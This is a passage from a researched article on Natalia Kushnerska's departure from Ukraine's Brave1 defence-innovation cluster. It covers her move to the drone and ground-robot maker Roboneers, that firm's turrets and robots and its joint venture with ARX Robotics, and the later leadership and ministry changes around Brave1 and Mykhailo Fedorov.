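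The question was already familiar at the time. At the forum she opened in February 2025, Swarmer's Serhii Kuprienko said that Ukraine had no autonomous systems at the front yet, and blamed this on too little investment and on fear of a fully autonomous "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. There had also been mistakes, such as when a Russian Lancet drone, in footage from January 2024, locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight.

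The government's position is clearer than Kushnerska's. According to Small Wars Journal, its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, and it has supported United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The prohibition must apply to the choice of target rather than to all AI, since terminal guidance works in the last seconds of an attack. CSIS found that operators could override the software and that people kept the decision to engage, though the military wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else.

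Max Makarchuk, who led Brave1's work on AI, said the cluster moved gradually on automation and adapted a technology for mass production only after confirming that it was useful in practice, according to Charter 97's *Killer Robots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The same article describes a ten-level scale for introducing automation in drones. Makarchuk's remarks concern how to introduce the technology and do not settle who should approve a strike.

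When Kushnerska joined Roboneers, she spoke of making autonomy "the standard on the battlefield", dev.ua reported. It is unclear what kind of autonomy she meant, as Ukraine has no legal definition of the term. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military often calls a machine autonomous if it simply has no crew, or if it can navigate or track a target by itself.

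## Leaving Brave1 and joining Roboneers

### The departure, May to August 2025

Kushnerska had directed the Innovation Development Fund for less than half a year when news leaked that she would leave Brave1. In late May 2025 Forbes Ukraine published a plan to reorganise the Ministry of Digital Transformation, summarised in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs will lay off 200 employees*. The ministry intended to cut about 200 posts, a quarter of its staff, within three months. Fedorov would get four new deputies with experience in technology businesses. Brave1 would take in 300 military personnel, and Kushnerska would step down as its head. Several people close to the cluster confirmed her departure to Forbes, which reported that she would stay at the ministry in a role not yet announced.

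An overhaul of the ministry would almost certainly have affected Brave1, because grants to startups through the cluster took up 75% of the ministry's 2025 budget of 4 billion hryvnias.

The ministry confirmed the change on 3 June. It said Kushnerska was leaving for "a new role" in its ecosystem, dev.ua reported. Viktor Rudenko, who had spent more than 15 years in public administration, partly at the Ministry of Justice, became acting director of the fund. Andriy Hrytsenyuk took over Brave1. He had been an IT director at some of Ukraine's largest banks before he joined the ministry's team in 2023 and managed Diia, the government's app for public services.

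Two months later, on 1 August, dev.ua's *Former Brave1 CEO Natalia Kushnerska joins Roboneers, a company that produces drones* reported her LinkedIn announcement that she had become the firm's chief operating officer. She called the move "a commitment" and not just a career step.

### Why Kushnerska left

The ministry described her departure as part of its structural changes and gave no further explanation. dev.ua later wrote that Kushnerska herself had announced in June that she was stepping down, but it did not quote her. Searches found no explanation in her own words, so it is unclear whether she resigned or the ministry replaced her.

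It is also unclear whether she ever took up the new role. No job title or list of tasks turned up for her. By contrast, Valeria Ionan, a deputy minister who stepped down on 27 May in the same reorganisation, became one of Fedorov's "super advisors" and immediately published a list of her new tasks, including representing Brave1 abroad, according to dev.ua. Kushnerska's LinkedIn announcement, as far as dev.ua quotes it, does not mention a ministry job either. She may have held one for a few weeks, or the offer from Roboneers may have come first. "Ecosystem" could be stretched to cover Brave1's member companies, including Roboneers, but that does not fit Forbes's report that she would stay at the ministry.

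The ministry may have wanted Brave1 to work more closely with the military, since it described the new leadership as a team of civilian and military specialists. That explains the 300 military personnel better than the choice of Hrytsenyuk. In January 2026 he told dev.ua that he had often regretted his lack of combat experience and military education, and that he asked scientists and soldiers for short lectures on subjects he needed to understand. His career in banking and digital services fits another part of the plan, to run the ministry more like a business, with measurable targets. This connection is inferred from his biography, and the ministry did not give it as a reason for replacing Kushnerska.

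### What Roboneers makes

Roboneers has brought together programmers, engineers and former soldiers since 2014. It makes drones, ground robots, remotely controlled gun turrets and the software for them. Its two best-known products are the ShaBlya turret, also called the Sabre or Saber (the meaning of the Ukrainian word), and the Rys ground robot, also called the Lynx. The company's English announcements use "Sablynx" for a line of turrets that seems to be the ShaBlya, because the weapon versions match.

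The turret lets a soldier aim and fire a gun remotely using its camera feed. A version that Roboneers introduced in spring 2026 carries two AK-74 assault rifles, which can fire together or separately, according to IT Ukraine Association's *Roboneers Upgrades "Lynx Pro" and "Lynx+" UGVs* (2026). It has two daytime cameras, one for searching a wide area and one for precise aiming, and a thermal camera for night use. Other versions carry machine guns or 40 mm grenade launchers. The turret can draw power from a ground robot or its own battery.

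The Rys (Lynx) robots carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers. The newest, the Lynx+, has a range of up to 80 kilometres. In May 2026 the company extended the range of the Lynx Pro to 40 kilometres.

When she joined, Kushnerska wrote that her experience of building systems at the national level, combined with the team's technical skills, could "help us make autonomy the standard on the battlefield". But the updates Roboneers announced a year later mainly helped human operators stay connected to their machines. At soldiers' request, the company added a Wi-Fi link with a range of up to 60 metres through a repeater, for places where mobile and Starlink signals do not reach. Operators control the twin-rifle turret over a cable or Starlink. The announcement described no feature that lets a machine choose its own route or target. Roboneers may be developing such features without advertising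 them, but the products it described in August 2026 were remotely controlled.

Kushnerska also stressed the need to increase the production of ground robots in Ukraine. There the company has made more visible progress.

### From funder to manufacturer

In April 2025, while still at Brave1, Kushnerska named two Roboneers products, the ShaBlya and the Rys, among the work of the cluster's members. Being a member does not mean Roboneers received a grant, because Brave1 also helped companies with testing, paperwork and introductions. Searches found neither a record of a grant to the firm nor a statement ruling one out.

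She left a state body that funded manufacturers to join one of them. dev.ua reported the move without comment, and no source found discusses it as a possible conflict of interest or alleges wrongdoing. At Brave1, she did not have sole authority over grants or purchase contracts.

Roboneers probably valued her because she had spent more than two years helping companies through testing and codification, which it still has to complete for each new product. It completed the codification of the twin-rifle turret in August 2026, for example, though the announcement does not mention her.

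By then the firm probably needed orders and factories more than grants. Hrytsenyuk told dev.ua in January 2026 that Brave1 had taken ground robots for logistics off its list of top funding priorities. He said the cluster generally stopped concentrating on a type of product once enough companies were making it. The Rys is a logistics ground robot, and demand for such machines at the front has grown fast. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in August 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *Український бойовий модуль "Шабля" поставили на НРК GEREON* (2026). The monthly number had more than tripled since the start of the year.

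### The joint venture with ARX Robotics

On 25 June 2026, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk, Roboneers and the German company ARX Robotics agreed to set up a joint venture called ARX Industries. It will build Rys Pro robots for Ukraine's forces at plants in Ukraine and Germany, and maintain them. The partners plan to assemble thousands of robots in the first year and tens of thousands annually after that. Both governments support the venture. These details are from IT Ukraine Association's *Roboneers and ARX Robotics Establish Joint Venture for UGV Production* (2026), the text of which comes from Roboneers.

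The two companies then began to combine their products. They signed a technical partnership in Kyiv on 4 October, during a visit by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with President Volodymyr Zelensky present. On 29 October they completed the first integration and tests of the ShaBlya turret on ARX's GEREON, a medium-sized ground robot already in use in Ukraine. The GEREON handles driving and reconnaissance, and the turret provides firepower. By the end of 2026 the companies intend to fit the GEREON with two versions of the turret, one for a heavy machine gun and one for a grenade launcher. РБК-Україна took these details from a press release in which the companies say the first deliveries will depend on the needs of Ukraine's forces.

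The second agreement lets Roboneers sell turrets for another company's robots as well as its own. The joint venture matches what Kushnerska said about increasing production. A chief operating officer would normally have a large part in such a project, but the published accounts do not describe hers. The October press release quotes the firm's chief executive, Anton Skrypnyk.

It is not certain that she still holds the post. The latest dated confirmation is from August 2025, though no report of her leaving has turned up. IT Arena, a technology conference, lists her as chief operating officer of Roboneers in an undated speaker biography. Her absence from the 2026 announcements is only weak evidence that she has left, since companies usually quote their chief executive in announcements.

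### Brave1 under Hrytsenyuk

Brave1 kept growing after Kushnerska left. By May 2026 it had about 2,500 member companies and more than 5,000 registered developments, according to dev.ua's *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations*. Hrytsenyuk had counted over 800 grants by January, up from the roughly 500 that Kushnerska reported nine months earlier.

He also continued her shift towards products the state had requested. Recent competitions covered anti-aircraft missiles, a Ukrainian alternative to the American HIMARS rocket system, AI and explosives. Eight companies won contracts in the latest missile competition. Brave1 reviewed the progress of missile projects with the manufacturers every week or two, and brought in university scientists when a design had problems.

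The online marketplace planned under Kushnerska opened a few months before Hrytsenyuk took over. His team then let military units buy from it with points they earn for results in combat. This partly addressed a problem Kushnerska had named, that companies could make more than the state bought. Hrytsenyuk said some makers of good products had been using only 10–20% of their capacity because the state did not order from them centrally, and that their results had since "skyrocketed", though he gave no figures. His interviewer raised a complaint that competition for points had stopped units from sharing information with their neighbours. Hrytsenyuk said he had not seen this and that any such cases were probably isolated.

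Brave1 had sued for refunds of 11 of the 800 grants. Hrytsenyuk thought this compared very well with venture capital, where investors can recover their money if one startup in ten succeeds. The comparison is too generous, because a project can fail without the company breaking its contract. He acknowledged that some recipients could not expand production or had lost out to competitors. Since 2025, the banks that hold the grant money have checked spending in advance so that fewer companies have to repay it.

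### Fedorov's dismissal and the stalled transfer

Parliament released Fedorov as minister of digital transformation on 13 January 2026 and appointed him defence minister the next day, and his deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov became acting digital minister, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Changes in the digital agency*. In May, Bornyakov said he was ready to hand everything related to defence innovation to the Ministry of Defence and expected a decision to move Brave1 there. The government saw sense in moving the cluster closer to its main customer. The transfer would also have brought Brave1 back under Fedorov, whose new team Bornyakov called the ministry's strongest ever.

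Hrytsenyuk was less interested. In June he told dev.ua that Brave1 was a separate legal entity that already worked with both ministries, and that the question was only "a budget line".

Before the move took place, Fedorov lost his post as defence minister after six months. On 15 July Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be part of the new government. *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026) describes the reshuffle and allegedly slow changes to mobilisation as the pretext. Zelensky cited Fedorov's conflict with the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, as the reason. Michigan Public's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026) reports that Fedorov blamed Syrskyi for blocking modernisation and that people in several cities protested against the dismissal. *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government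 shake-up* (2026), an AP report published by PBS, describes a wider disagreement about tactics between traditionalists in the armed forces and younger innovators.

The dismissal left Brave1 without its most powerful supporter in government. LB.ua reported that Fedorov said it was important to watch what would happen to the cluster and his former ministry. An August headline linked from dev.ua's *For civilian technologies in Ukraine, they want to create their own analogue* described Brave1 as "stuck" between the two ministries, with Bornyakov leaving the decision to the new ministers.

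In practice Brave1 stayed with the digital ministry. Oksana Ferchuk, the new digital minister, told parliament's digital transformation committee on 20 August that supporting Brave1 was among her ministry's goals, and named a deputy who was responsible for it. She also wanted to build a similar system for civilian technology. In the autumn the government announced on its website that the digital ministry was launching an investment portal for Brave1's developers. No report of a transfer had appeared by early December 2026.

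Bornyakov also kept a role, becoming chair of Brave1's supervisory board on 6 August. He wanted grants to lead to mass-produced weapons for the army and hoped to attract more foreign investors, according to dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster*. Later that month, Lyubov Shypovych, who runs a charity that supplies drones to soldiers, became his deputy, LB.ua's *Dignitas co-founder Lyubov Shypovych appointed deputy chair of Brave1 supervisory board* reported.

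Fedorov followed Kushnerska into the private sector. In August he told 24 Канал that he wanted to keep working there on some of the ideas he had begun at the Ministry of Defence. A month later he announced a private project, the "Army of Robots", modelled on the state's earlier "Army of Drones", and began looking for engineers and defence companies to join, according to the Center for Investigative Journalism, a Ukrainian news outlet.
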